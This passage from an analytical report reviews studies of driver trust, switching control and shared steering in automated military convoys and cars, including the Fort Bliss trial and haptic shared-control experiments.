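Facial expressions differed between the groups. The oldest group showed significantly more happiness and contempt than the others. The happiness formula includes unit 12, and the contempt formula includes it on the right side of the face, so a smile can raise both scores. These drivers, who were also the most extraverted, may have smiled more. The agreeable group showed less anger, fear and surprise. Those formulas also overlap, so the three low scores are not independent findings.

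The researchers also examined ten-second windows around hand-offs, takeovers, errors made with the automation on and errors made with it off. The anxious group reacted most strongly to errors, with more anger, contempt, fear and surprise. The youngest group's expressions changed most around switches in both directions, while the agreeable group reacted little to switches or errors.

Six expressions, four kinds of event and four groups give 96 average curves to compare. Some are likely to stand out by chance, and Neubauer and colleagues describe the most striking ones without reporting a statistical test of the differences. Even a real reaction would be hard to interpret, because a driver who looks startled around the time of a takeover may be reacting to the gust of wind or the pedestrian that prompted it rather than showing distrust of the automation.

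Expressiveness did not follow driving performance either. The oldest and youngest groups made errors more often, but the oldest and anxious groups were more expressive. Neubauer and colleagues accept that expressions had no uniform relationship to performance or to use of the automation. They argue that the patterns become more consistent once drivers are grouped by their traits, but this argument holds only if the groups reflect real differences between drivers.

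All of this assumes that facial movements reveal emotions, which is doubtful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a review of more than 1,000 findings. Barrett, one of the reviewers, says that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* calls the relationship between emotions and facial displays "weak and variable". Some emotions may be easier to detect than others. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, software scores for people watching videos matched their own reports of joy but not of sadness. Fear and anger would probably be more useful than joy for assessing a driver's trust.

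*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly in a car simulator. In the most alarming of four conditions, the automated car cornered and braked hard as a pedestrian crossed in front of it. The 32 participants turned a knob throughout the ride to show how comfortable they felt, and their ratings dropped sharply. The researchers could analyse 24 faces, and 15 of them showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine showed happiness, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief. Fear was never the dominant expression. When participants met the same event again, only one reacted with the same intensity.

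These participants were passengers who did not steer, and the software was not OpenFace. The camera's position and the eye-tracking glasses that some of them wore may also have hidden expressions. Still, a system that relied on faces would have missed discomfort that the same people reported with the knob.

Emotion may matter to trust even if a camera can't detect it. Avetisyan, Abolarin and Yang (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, asked people which emotions they would expect to feel in response to an automated vehicle's performance. Confidence was associated with higher trust, and hostile and anxious emotions with lower trust. People may feel differently behind the wheel than they predict, but the finding suggests that asking drivers about their emotions could be more useful than filming them.

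### Do some drivers need no help with trust?

Neubauer and colleagues conclude that some drivers may not need display changes, messages about the automation's planned actions, or other measures to correct their trust. They judge that the oldest group trusted the automation too much, the anxious group trusted it too little, and the agreeable group's trust was the best calibrated. They describe the youngest group as biased against automation from the start.

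These judgements go well beyond the data. The researchers classify the anxious drivers as undertrusting because they reacted strongly to errors while making relatively few. But these drivers lost the most trust in the bad automation that also steered, and they may have been right to, because drivers who had that version available scored worse on average than they did in the manual lap.

The evidence that the oldest group trusted the automation too much has a similar weakness. Part of that evidence is that the group showed more anger and fear while driving manually than while the automation was on. But drivers chose when to take over, so they may have been driving manually at more of the difficult moments, when anyone might look tense.

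Neubauer and colleagues also did not test any way to correct drivers' trust. To find out which drivers need this, researchers would have to sort a new, larger sample by questionnaire, give half of each group better information about the automation, and see whose driving improved. Until someone does this, a convoy unit has little reason to withhold such information from drivers whose trust appears well calibrated. It takes little effort to tell every driver that the automation drifts wide in crosswinds, and leaving out a driver whom the questionnaire has misclassified could cause a crash.

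### When reported trust and behaviour agree

Recent experiments with automated cars have measured drivers' reported trust alongside several kinds of behaviour. None involved a convoy, but they help to show when reported trust is a good guide to how much drivers rely on the automation.

In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people drove a simulated car with Level 3 automation on a motorway. They could watch YouTube videos while the automation drove, and could switch it off whenever they thought it necessary. Eight times during each 15-minute drive, a researcher asked them over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

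The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told participants that half their payment depended on driving performance. Average trust fell from 5.72 in the first drive to 3.77 in the second. Takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive, and the share of time spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%.

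Ebinger and colleagues attribute these changes to risk, but swerving is also a sign of worse automation, so some participants may have been responding to reliability, as the Army's drivers did. Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that growing familiarity should have raised trust in the second drive, so the order would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. That is reasonable for trust, but people may also have looked away from the videos because they were getting bored.

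In a third drive, the automation failed twice, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the participants experienced these failures early in the drive and half late. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the early-failure group, trust had begun to rise again 10 seconds after the second failure ended, and it fully recovered during the drive. Participants also watched the road more after the failure, then returned to their earlier level of monitoring.

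A questionnaire at the end of that drive could have missed the drop and recovery in trust. If a follower truck swerves once in the first hour of a long run, its driver may report high trust on arrival, despite having spent several minutes with a hand ready to take over. The simulated failures hurt nobody, so trust may have recovered faster than it would in a real convoy. A soldier whose truck had nearly left a mountain road would probably need longer to trust the automation again.

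### When they diverge

Petkac and colleagues found a mismatch between drivers' questionnaire answers and their behaviour. They analysed 25 drivers who went through eight near-collisions in an automated car simulator. The car behaved the same for everyone, but the researchers told one group to supervise it as a Level 2 system and told the other it was a Level 3 system. From video, they scored how high each driver's hands were on the steering wheel, treating higher hands as a sign of lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 on a five-point scale and the Level 3 group averaged 2.45, a significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly on two trust questionnaires, one of which was the Checklist.

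The hand positions that Petkac and colleagues measured may show only that drivers followed instructions. The researchers had told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, and the Level 3 group only to be ready to take over on request. This explanation is much simpler than the one the researchers suggest, which is that hand position captures something questionnaires miss, perhaps because memories of trust fade before people answer. In the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, the reverse of what the measure assumes. Instructions would also affect hand position in convoys, because a soldier ordered to keep both hands on the wheel will do so whether or not they trust the truck.

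Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, gave 30 young men a 12-item trust questionnaire and then had them drive manually, with Level 2 automation and with Level 4 automation. Trust scores did not significantly predict how the men's monitoring, hazard detection or braking time changed between the two automated conditions. These three changes were also largely unrelated to one another, so a driver who watched the instruments much more closely at Level 2 than at Level 4 was not necessarily quicker to brake.

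With 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant. Some of the correlations Tang and colleagues found were as high as 0.34, so they could have missed a moderate link. They also measured trust before the men had any experience of the automation. In the Army's simulator, a few minutes of driving changed how people used the automation, so a rating from before the drive may soon be out of date.

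Other work has found that reported trust agrees closely with behaviour. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment by Hergeth and others (2016) in which reported trust was strongly related to how often people checked on the automation. Studies may disagree partly because they asked about trust at different times. Ebinger and colleagues asked during the drive, and the group's average trust changed along with its average behaviour, but this does not show that the most trusting individuals took over least.

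### Measuring trust in a real convoy

In both the convoy simulator and the car experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, people noticed when automation drove badly and reported less trust in it. The same is probably true in follower trucks, provided the driver can see or feel the faults. A driver can easily notice a truck wandering in its lane, but may not learn that its sensors cannot detect a particular kind of crater until the truck reaches one.

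An army could track trust in the field by copying the intercom question and asking each driver over the radio for a numerical rating at set points along the route. It should ask about each function separately, because *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) warns that a general trust rating may hide differences between a vehicle's capabilities. For example, a driver in a follower vehicle might reasonably trust the automation to hold a gap but not to stop for a pedestrian.

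Drivers would also have to answer the questions over more than one day. Walker and colleagues describe an on-road study in which 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured with the Checklist, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The Army's drivers had one 12-minute lap with each version, so their ratings reflect first impressions.

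## Does a person who can intervene improve the driving?

Even drivers with perfectly calibrated trust in the automation add nothing to the driving if it drives better than they do on every part of the route, because they should then leave it on throughout. A human-autonomy team consists of people and automated systems that depend on each other to reach a common goal. Such a team can outperform both the person and the automation only if each is better than the other in some situations, control switches between them at the right times, and switching causes little trouble.

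### The arithmetic of switching

In an invented example, a route has 50 straight segments and 50 curved ones. The driver makes an error on 4% of each kind. The automation makes an error on 1% of the straight segments and 10% of the curved ones. The table gives the expected number of errors per trip.

| Who drives | Straight segments | Curved segments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver throughout | 2 | 2 | 4 |
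| Automation throughout | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Automation on straights, driver on curves | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Each drives a random half | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Driver on straights, automation on curves | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Ideal switching reduces the total to 2.5 errors, compared with the driver's 4. The whole gain over the driver comes from the straights, where the automation makes a quarter as many errors as the driver. If engineers cut the automation's error rate on curves to 3%, it would make 2 errors in total on its own, and a driver who intervened could only add to them.

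Random switching gives 4.75 errors, so a driver who switches without regard to the road does worse than one who never uses the automation. Most real drivers would fall somewhere between random and ideal. If the driver makes the better choice on a share q of the segments of each kind, then:

expected errors = 7 − 4.5q

To beat their own unaided driving, they have to choose correctly more than two-thirds of the time.

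That is before counting the cost of the switches. Suppose the curved segments form ten separate bends, and the driver takes over before each bend and hands back control after it. That makes 20 switches. If each causes 0.1 errors on average, perhaps because the truck wobbles as the driver grips the wheel, they add 2 errors and raise the ideal total to 4.5. The driver would have done better to steer the whole way. Switching improves on the better member of the team only if:

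number of switches × errors per switch < errors of the better member alone − errors with ideal switching

The right-hand side here is 1.5, so the driver has to make fewer than 15 switches. Whether that is possible depends on how the curves are grouped as well as how many there are. If all 50 curved segments lay on one mountain pass, two switches would be enough, and the total would be 2.7.

Late switches also add errors. If each of the ten bends is five segments long and the driver always takes over one segment late, the automation drives ten curved segments that the driver should have driven, which adds 0.6 errors. Handing back control one segment late after every bend adds only 0.3 errors, because the driver and the automation are closer in ability on the straights.

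In a convoy, a clumsy switch can also affect the trucks behind. Cheung and colleagues define spacing error as the difference between the actual gap and the desired one. They call a convoy string stable if these errors shrink as they pass from one vehicle to the next. If the errors grow, the column stretches and bunches. For example, if a driver brakes while taking over and creates a 5-metre error, and each truck behind enlarges it by 20%, the error exceeds 10 metres four trucks back. A driver who thinks only about their own truck will underestimate how much switching disrupts the convoy.

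In the example, all errors are equally serious and error rates stay fixed. In practice, a driver might accept several small lane errors to avoid one collision, and might steer worse than usual after an hour of watching the automation. Researchers therefore have to measure the team's driving directly. The Army simulator experiment with free switching could not do this fully, because it had no laps with the automation on throughout.

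### A person and an unmanned vehicle at Fort Bliss

In September 2008, the Army ran an experiment at Fort Bliss that compared manual driving with two ways of combining a person and automation (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*). Thirteen soldiers took turns at a workstation inside an armoured vehicle that someone else was driving. Each soldier guided a smaller unmanned vehicle along about 3.3 km of desert road at up to 16 km/h, using its camera and a map. This was remote supervision rather than path following, because the unmanned vehicle had a route planned in advance and did not retrace a leader's track.

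The course included obstacles the automation could not handle. Traffic cones were too short for the vehicle's laser sensors to detect, and the planned route ran through some of them, including a slalom with cones 15 metres apart. Barrels were tall enough to detect, so the automation could steer around them. The soldiers also had to take the vehicle off the route to read a sign, then bring it back.

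Each soldier completed two missions in each of three modes:

- **Remote driving:** the soldier steered with a joystick and controlled the accelerator and brake throughout.
- **Autonomy with remote driving:** the vehicle drove itself until it reached an obstacle that needed a person. The soldier then took over, drove past the obstacle and returned control to the automation.
- **Autonomy with a movable waypoint:** the soldier could shift the automation's target, a point 20 to 60 metres ahead, to one side or the other. The automation stayed on and chose the path to that point.

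The table gives average results for driving and for questions that the soldiers had to answer on the way.

| Measure | Remote driving | Autonomy with remote driving | Autonomy with waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 16.7 min | 23.8 min | 24.5 min |
| Time to pass an obstacle | 19.6 s | 26.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Time halted at an obstacle | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Distance from the ideal path at obstacles | 1.21 m | 1.21 m | 2.25 m |
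| Time to answer a forecasting question | 11.3 s | 8.8 s | 12.8 s |
| Accuracy on forecasting questions (maximum 1) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The soldiers were fastest when they drove remotely the whole way. Adding autonomy made missions take more than 40% longer and did not bring the vehicle closer to the ideal path. With the waypoint, it strayed almost twice as far. On these measures, the soldiers and the automation together did no better than the soldiers alone. They presumably did better than the automation would have alone, since it would have driven into the cones, but the experiment did not test this. Alban and colleagues also do not report how many cones the vehicle hit, which would have been a more useful measure of error.

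The path measure may favour remote driving, because Alban and colleagues defined the ideal path by having an expert drive the course remotely. A vehicle that safely passed a barrel on the opposite side from the expert would still have scored badly.

Part of the delay came from switching control, because the vehicle had to stop before a soldier could take over from the automation. This accounts for 2.8 of the 6.8 extra seconds at each obstacle. The halts came with the change of control. Alban and colleagues measured almost no halting when soldiers drove remotely throughout, although their closing discussion attributes the longest halts to teleoperation. The soldiers asked for a way to take over without stopping.

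The ten planned manoeuvres and the detour to read a sign seem to account for only about two of the seven extra minutes. The automation probably also drove more slowly on open stretches, so a smoother switch would not have recovered all of the lost time.

With autonomy and remote driving, the soldiers had control 53% of the time, which Alban and colleagues describe as a cut of about 45% in the driving task. But the missions were longer. If the 53% applies to the whole mission, the soldiers drove for about 12.6 minutes instead of 16.7, a reduction of only a quarter.

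The waypoint was meant to avoid the stop, and it did shorten the halts, but ten of the 13 soldiers found it harder to intervene with the waypoint than by remote driving. Some described "fighting the bot". The soldiers rated remote driving 9 out of 10, the autonomy 7 and the waypoint 4. Alban and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the half-day of training and partly to a possible lack of trust among soldiers who normally drove tanks. Distrust does not explain the results very convincingly, since all 13 said they would use the autonomy in the field. The soldiers complained that the vehicle did not respond as they wanted, and more training might have helped them predict what it would do.

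The experimenters also gave the soldiers cues about which mode to use, so the results are weak evidence of how well soldiers choose when to intervene. The course had so many obstacles requiring a person that the automation had few chances to be useful. A follower truck on a clear road would need far fewer interventions, and the soldiers themselves thought the autonomy would be most useful when there was "a lot of distance to cover", as in a convoy.

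### Did the automation free the soldiers' attention?

Automation that drives no better than a person may still be worth having if it lets that person do something else. The Fort Bliss soldiers said the autonomy would let them look for roadside bombs, and that they could not do other mission tasks properly while driving remotely.

The experiment's measurements offer less support. About once a minute, the soldiers heard a question over their headphones. Some questions were about facts, such as the vehicle's heading, and some were about what had just happened. The mode did not significantly affect how quickly or accurately the soldiers answered these. Other questions required a forecast, such as how long it would take to reach a certain area. The soldiers answered these fastest with autonomy and remote driving, and most accurately when driving remotely throughout, although the difference in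 accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Alban and colleagues suggest that someone who is steering already has the vehicle's state in mind, whereas a supervisor has to search the display for it. Most of the questions were about the vehicle, which gave the person steering an advantage. Questions about a figure on a dune or a disturbed patch of road would have better tested whether the soldiers used their free attention to look for threats.

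The soldiers also did not report significantly less mental demand or effort in either of the modes with autonomy. Only two of the six parts of the NASA Task Load Index differed significantly between modes. With the waypoint, soldiers felt more frustrated and thought they performed worse.

### Looking for bombs from a follower truck

Army researchers were also studying this division of work in convoys, and in 2008 Davis, Animashaun and colleagues published *Evaluation of semi-autonomous convoy driving* in the *Journal of Field Robotics*. Around that time the Army was developing Convoy Active Safety Technologies (CAST), a kit for automating existing trucks. According to Magnuson's *Robo-convoy*, the aim was to let drivers behind a lead vehicle stop driving and scan their surroundings for bombs and other threats, for less than $20,000 per truck.

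The CAST kit connected to the steering wheel and used radar, laser sensors and cameras. The driver could press a red button to switch the automation off if an attacker cut into the column. Jean, in *Army, Marine Corps in pursuit of robotic convoy systems*, describes an Army Research Laboratory trial in which soldiers looked for hidden bombs, once while driving and once with CAST driving. James Lowrie, a director at Lockheed Martin, which worked on CAST, told Jean that the soldiers saw 25% more bombs with CAST, saw them from further away, and had no rear-end collisions.

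This is the most direct evidence that automation can help convoy drivers find threats, but it comes from a company with an interest in the result. The percentage is hard to judge without the number of bombs, because finding five instead of four would be a 25% improvement. If all the soldiers drove manually first, practice may also explain some of the improvement. The lack of rear-end collisions shows an advantage for CAST only if soldiers had some when they drove manually.

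### Whose workload falls?

Drivers often share the job of looking for threats. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, studied a simulated three-car convoy with a driver and a lookout in each car. The experiment involved 240 people in 40 teams of six, far more than the Fort Bliss trial, but only three had served in the military. The lead driver kept to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the other two drivers followed at 100 feet (30 metres). All six team members searched for objects such as a particular vehicle or pedestrian, and the lookouts also monitored a stream of shapes on a tablet.

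Each team completed four 16-minute drives in random order. In one, they had no assistance. In another, all three cars drove themselves, but the drivers had to stay attentive in case they needed to take back control. In a third, software alerted the lead car's lookout when it detected the target. The fourth combined the automation with the alerts.

The drivers' workload fell when the cars drove themselves. On scales from 0 to 100, their average ratings fell from 28 to 15 for physical demand and from 50 to 39 for effort. Mental demand fell less, from 52 to 46, perhaps because the drivers still had to watch the road. The lookouts rated mental demand at 64 both with and without the automation, and their overall workload hardly changed.

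The automation therefore relieved the people who already had the lighter job. The drivers could have used their spare attention to search more, but if they did, it did not noticeably lighten the lookouts' load. The lookouts may have stayed busy because of their tablets, which the drivers could not operate for them. To use the drivers' spare attention, a convoy commander would probably have to give them a specific job, such as watching one side of the road.

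Stevenson's results show how demanding people found their tasks, but not whether the teams found more targets or drove better. A driver with a lower workload might search more carefully, or might just relax. Relaxing would be valuable on a long haul, but it would not help the team find bombs.

### When driver and car take turns being available

*Investigating the Effects of Driver-Vehicle Availability in Human-Autonomous Vehicle Teaming (HAVT)* (2025) describes an experiment in which fourteen people edited documents while commuting in a simulated car with Level 3 automation. The route passed several construction sites, some with workers present. As the car approached a site, a touchscreen could display a question about possible hazards for the driver to answer. If the driver didn't answer before the car reached a set distance from the site, the software chose how to proceed.

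The experimenters varied whether the driver and the car's automation were available to help. Sometimes both were. Sometimes the driver signaled on the touchscreen that they were unavailable, and could then work without interruption. At other times, dense fog interfered with the car's sensors and made the automation unavailable.

Luster and Pitts, in *Is My Car My Teammate?*, report that drivers completed more of their editing, and more accurately, when they had signalled that they were unavailable. When the car's questions did appear, drivers assessed the road correctly 93% of the time, but only 64% of their answers reached the car in time. If late answers were as accurate as prompt ones, only about 60% of the questions produced a correct answer that the car could use.

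In fog, drivers took control 45% of the time, which they described as stepping in to help the car. It is uncertain whether this helped, because fog can obscure the road for people as well as for cameras. The ability to intervene is most useful when the driver can still see what the sensors can't, as with the cones at Fort Bliss.

These preliminary results come from 14 people, were not tested statistically, and do not show whether the car drove more safely with help. The drivers' feelings are also a poor guide to safety. They felt most like part of a team when the car requested their input, with 79% saying so, even though over a third of that input did not arrive in time.

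Better information may help people decide when to intervene. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that when an automated car shared what it had detected, drivers in complex city settings switched the automation off less often and were no slower to take over. In research aimed at remote operators, Bogg and Birrell's *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in an automated vehicle. In the invented example, preventing needless takeovers would reduce errors because the automation would drive more of the straights and there would be fewer switches. An alert that also discouraged necessary takeovers could easily cancel that benefit.

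### Better driving or more attention for other work?

A person who can intervene improves the driving most clearly by dealing with obstacles the automation can't detect or pass. At Fort Bliss, this made the vehicle usable on a course it could not have completed properly alone, but the person and automation together did no better than a person driving throughout. No experiment covered here shows a human-autonomy team driving better than both the person alone and the automation alone.

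Automation can improve some parts of driving that people find hard, particularly reacting to a sudden stop. The US Federal Highway Administration tested this in a simulator with a driver in the fourth car of a five-car platoon, where automation controlled the speed and gap. When the cars had to brake as hard as possible, drivers were better at avoiding a crash only if they had both a warning sound and automated braking. A driver with a warning was not an adequate substitute for automated braking in this emergency, so a convoy should keep automated braking active even when a driver has taken over the steering.

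The evidence that automation frees attention is stronger, at least in simulated convoys, where drivers found their work less demanding. There is less evidence that they use that attention well, though the CAST figures suggest that soldiers found more bombs, and the commuters edited documents better when the car did not interrupt them.

These two kinds of benefit can conflict. A driver who is searching a hillside for an ambush may not notice a low obstacle that the truck's sensors have missed, so Army planners can't count the same minute of attention as both supervision and a search for threats. The driver can do other work only in brief glances if the automation needs constant supervision. Automation that can drive for several minutes without supervision lets the driver do much more, but the driver will be less ready to help when something goes wrong.

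RAND estimated that a convoy with only a driver in each follower truck would put 28% fewer soldiers at risk than current practice. The reduction would be 37% if the followers were unmanned and 78% if the whole convoy were. For every 100 soldiers at risk today, keeping a driver in each follower would therefore put nine more at risk than leaving the followers unmanned.

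## Is a switch better than sharing the steering?

In the Army's convoy simulator, drivers with steering automation could switch it on or off at any time, but they could not steer together with it. The two main alternatives to a switch are shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer at the same time, and gradual transfer, in which authority passes from one to the other over several seconds. The human-driver experiments comparing these designs used a single simulated vehicle, with no convoy.

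### Three ways past a crate

Suppose a crate has fallen onto the breadcrumb trail. The follower's sensors miss it, but the driver sees it.

If the truck has an on-off switch, the driver presses a button or turns the wheel hard enough to trip a sensor. The automation stops steering at once. The driver passes the crate and then switches the automation back on.

In haptic shared control, the driver keeps both hands on the steering wheel while a motor turns it towards the automation's planned path. The driver feels the wheel pulling towards the crate, grips harder and overpowers the motor. Once the truck has passed the crate, the driver relaxes their grip and the motor steers back to the trail.

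In a gradual transfer, the driver requests control or responds to a takeover request, and the automation's influence then fades over a few seconds. This suits planned changes, such as reaching the end of a stretch of road that the automation can handle, but it is too slow to avoid a crate 20 metres ahead.

One formula describes all three designs:

u = a × h + (1 − a) × m

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's command, a is the human's share of authority, from 0 to 1, and u is the command the vehicle carries out. A switch allows only a = 0 and a = 1. A gradual transfer moves a from 0 to 1 over time. Shared control uses the values in between, and software can keep a at a fixed value. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) sets a to 0.5, so a remote operator and the automation have equal authority. Its designers chose that value by rule of thumb.

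In haptic shared control, nobody sets a directly. In a simplified model, the motor and the driver's arms each act like a spring pulling the wheel towards a preferred angle. The wheel settles where the two pulls balance, so:

a = driver's stiffness ÷ (driver's stiffness + motor's stiffness)

A driver whose arms are as stiff as the motor has a 0.5 share of the authority. If the driver tenses their arms until they are three times as stiff, that share rises to 0.75. The driver can therefore change the share in a moment, without finding a button.

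### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose the automation has now detected the crate too. The driver plans to pass 2 metres to its left, and the automation plans to pass 2 metres to its right. To miss the crate, the truck must be at least 1.5 metres to one side. Counting left as positive, h is +2 and m is −2. With equal shares:

u = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0

The truck drives straight into the crate, although either plan alone would have avoided it. If the driver's share is 0.75, the truck moves only 1 metre to the left, which is not enough. The truck avoids the crate only if the driver's share is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125.

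A switch avoids this problem because one plan always applies in full. A gradual transfer would be dangerous here because if *a* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 4 seconds, it spends 3 seconds in the range that leads to a collision.

Trautman (2015) argues in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the weighted average of two safe paths can be unsafe. This is partly because the automation picks its single best path without considering what the person is doing, before the two paths are averaged. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) found that averaging could make a simulated robot arm collide even when the simulated human made almost no mistakes. Averaging is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026).

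Smaller disagreements do less harm. If the driver plans to pass 2 metres to the left of the crate and the automation plans to pass 3 metres to the left, any blend of the two paths clears it. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) also distinguishes conflicts over which manoeuvre to make from conflicts over the exact path. Its design limits the motor to 5 newton metres of torque so that the driver can always overpower it.

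Automation can also adapt to the driver before the two steering commands are combined. In simulations in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020), the automation yields when the driver is steering firmly enough to avoid the obstacle, and holds its course when the driver is not. This works only if the automation has detected the obstacle, because otherwise it can't tell whether the driver is avoiding something or making a mistake.

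### Five ways to divide control

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when either the driver or the automation misses an obstacle. The study, partly funded by the US Army, simulated a single Humvee-type military truck, not a convoy. Eleven people steered it along an 850-metre track at a constant 36 km/h. They had to follow the centreline as closely as they could, but ten obstacles, each 2 metres wide, stood on it. Each obstacle came into view 40 metres ahead, about four seconds away.

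In every run, the researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the automation. Both parties could detect the other six. The drivers knew this would happen, but not where. They completed three runs in each of four modes, in random order, and the automation drove some runs alone as a fifth mode:

- **Manual:** the driver steered throughout.
- **Automatic:** the automation steered throughout.
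- **Autopilot:** the automation steered, and the driver could press a button to take over or hand back control.
- **Active safety:** the driver steered, and the automation took over if it predicted a collision.
- **Haptic shared control:** both acted on the steering wheel all the time.

The table shows how many obstacles the vehicle hit.

| Mode | Both could detect it | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation | All obstacles |
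|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | Not applicable | 20% |
| Automatic | 0 of 24 | Not applicable | 6 of 6 | 20% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |

Unlike the soldiers and automation at Fort Bliss, these teams clearly did better than either member alone. The researchers made this possible by hiding different obstacles from each party, which guaranteed that either would hit a fifth of the obstacles when driving alone. But the teams also hit nine obstacles that both parties could detect, and neither party hit any of these when driving alone.

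Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but only four fewer than autopilot in 330 obstacles. Across all obstacles, the three shared modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). However, active safety clearly did badly when the driver could not see the obstacle.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also measured how the vehicle passed the obstacles it avoided. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the average sideways deviation from the centreline, with large deviations given more weight. The second is the vehicle's distance from the obstacle when it had moved 1 metre off the centreline.

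| Mode | Both could detect it | Hidden from driver | Hidden from automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2.63 m; 11.4 m | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Automatic | 2.41 m; 10.3 m | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Autopilot | 2.40 m; 11.6 m | 2.33 m; 11.2 m | 3.15 m; 8.3 m |
| Active safety | 2.71 m; 11.5 m | 2.83 m; 9.0 m | 2.69 m; 11.0 m |
| Haptic shared control | 2.41 m; 12.1 m | 2.17 m; 11.9 m | 2.87 m; 9.7 m |

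Across all obstacles, drivers deviated significantly less when sharing the wheel than in the other two shared modes. They also began to swerve significantly earlier than with autopilot, but by less than a metre on average, or under a tenth of a second at that speed. These figures leave out every obstacle that the vehicle hit, which makes active safety look better than it was.

### Why each design has a weak side

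Whichever party is already steering can avoid an obstacle it detects without first having to gain control, as the other party would. With active safety, the automation had to turn a wheel that the driver was holding, and drivers who saw an empty road often would not let go. The same drivers hit nothing when the automation missed an obstacle, because they were already steering.

With autopilot, the difficulty was reversed. When drivers could not see an obstacle, they usually left the automation alone and it steered round the obstacle. When the automation missed one, drivers had to realise that the vehicle was not going to turn and then press the button. They hit only one of these 66 obstacles, but swerved late and wide.

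Sharing the wheel shortens both of these steps, since the driver's hands are already in place and can feel what the motor is doing. In this experiment, the automation also took account of the driver's current steering angle and revised its plan every 0.3 seconds, so it would soon have helped a driver who began to go left. Simply averaging two fixed plans might have worked much less well.

The strength of the motor creates another trade-off. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues tested it with 48 people in a simulated car at 60 km/h (*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, 2020). Pedestrians, deer and vehicles entered the lane about one second ahead, and the automation swerved left to avoid them. One group of 16 had a weak motor they could easily overpower. A second had a motor about three times as stiff. For the third, turning the wheel had no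 effect on the car during the swerve.

Each group met 128 obstacles with the automation working properly. The car hit 29 with the weak motor, six with the strong one and none when the driver had no influence on the steering. Startled drivers tend to resist a sudden swerve, and with the weak motor their resistance could keep the car from avoiding the obstacle.

The automation failed on the last drive. For half of each group, it swerved into oncoming traffic for no reason. Three of eight drivers crashed with the weak motor, seven of eight with the strong one and all eight when they had no influence. For the other half, the automation did nothing when an obstacle appeared. Crashes followed the same order, with two, four and six, but these differences were not statistically significant.

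Whether a strong motor is safer therefore depends on how often the automation swerves wrongly. If p is the proportion of swerves that are false alarms, the strong motor prevents more crashes than it causes when:

(1 − p) × (22.7% − 4.7%) > p × (87.5% − 37.5%)

This holds while p is below about 26%. The figure is very rough, because only eight drivers in each group experienced a false swerve, and a head-on crash is likely to be worse than hitting a deer. But it shows why leaving the driver in charge doesn't automatically make a weak motor the safer choice.

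### A newer comparison of a switch and a shared wheel

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with a switch that the driver operated through the wheel. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-way road at 50 km/h. In every automated drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

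Drivers reacted sooner with the shared wheel, used less peak force, and had a longer time to collision. The reaction times are hard to compare because the researchers recorded a reaction in one mode when the driver's torque opposed the motor's, and in the other when the driver gained authority. Time to collision is better evidence because it had the same definition in both modes. The shared wheel's advantage was smaller on that measure, about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 1.3 standard deviations for reaction time.

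The switch was also rather awkward. A light touch of 0.2 newton metres turned the automation off, and it began to return if the driver's torque stayed below that level for more than a second. A driver who relaxed halfway through overtaking could find the motor pulling again. The Army's drivers did not have this problem because they chose when to switch the automation back on. George and colleagues did not intend either design to represent the best available, so their results favour only this particular shared wheel over this particular switch.

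### Gradual transfer after the driver takes the wheel

Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020), in *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, tested several ways of returning the steering to a driver. Sixteen people sat in a simulated car on a motorway while cruise control held a 5-second headway throughout. The automation steered for five minutes while they searched for arrows on a laptop. They then took over the steering, either when a recorded voice told them to or, unprompted, after completing 280 searches.

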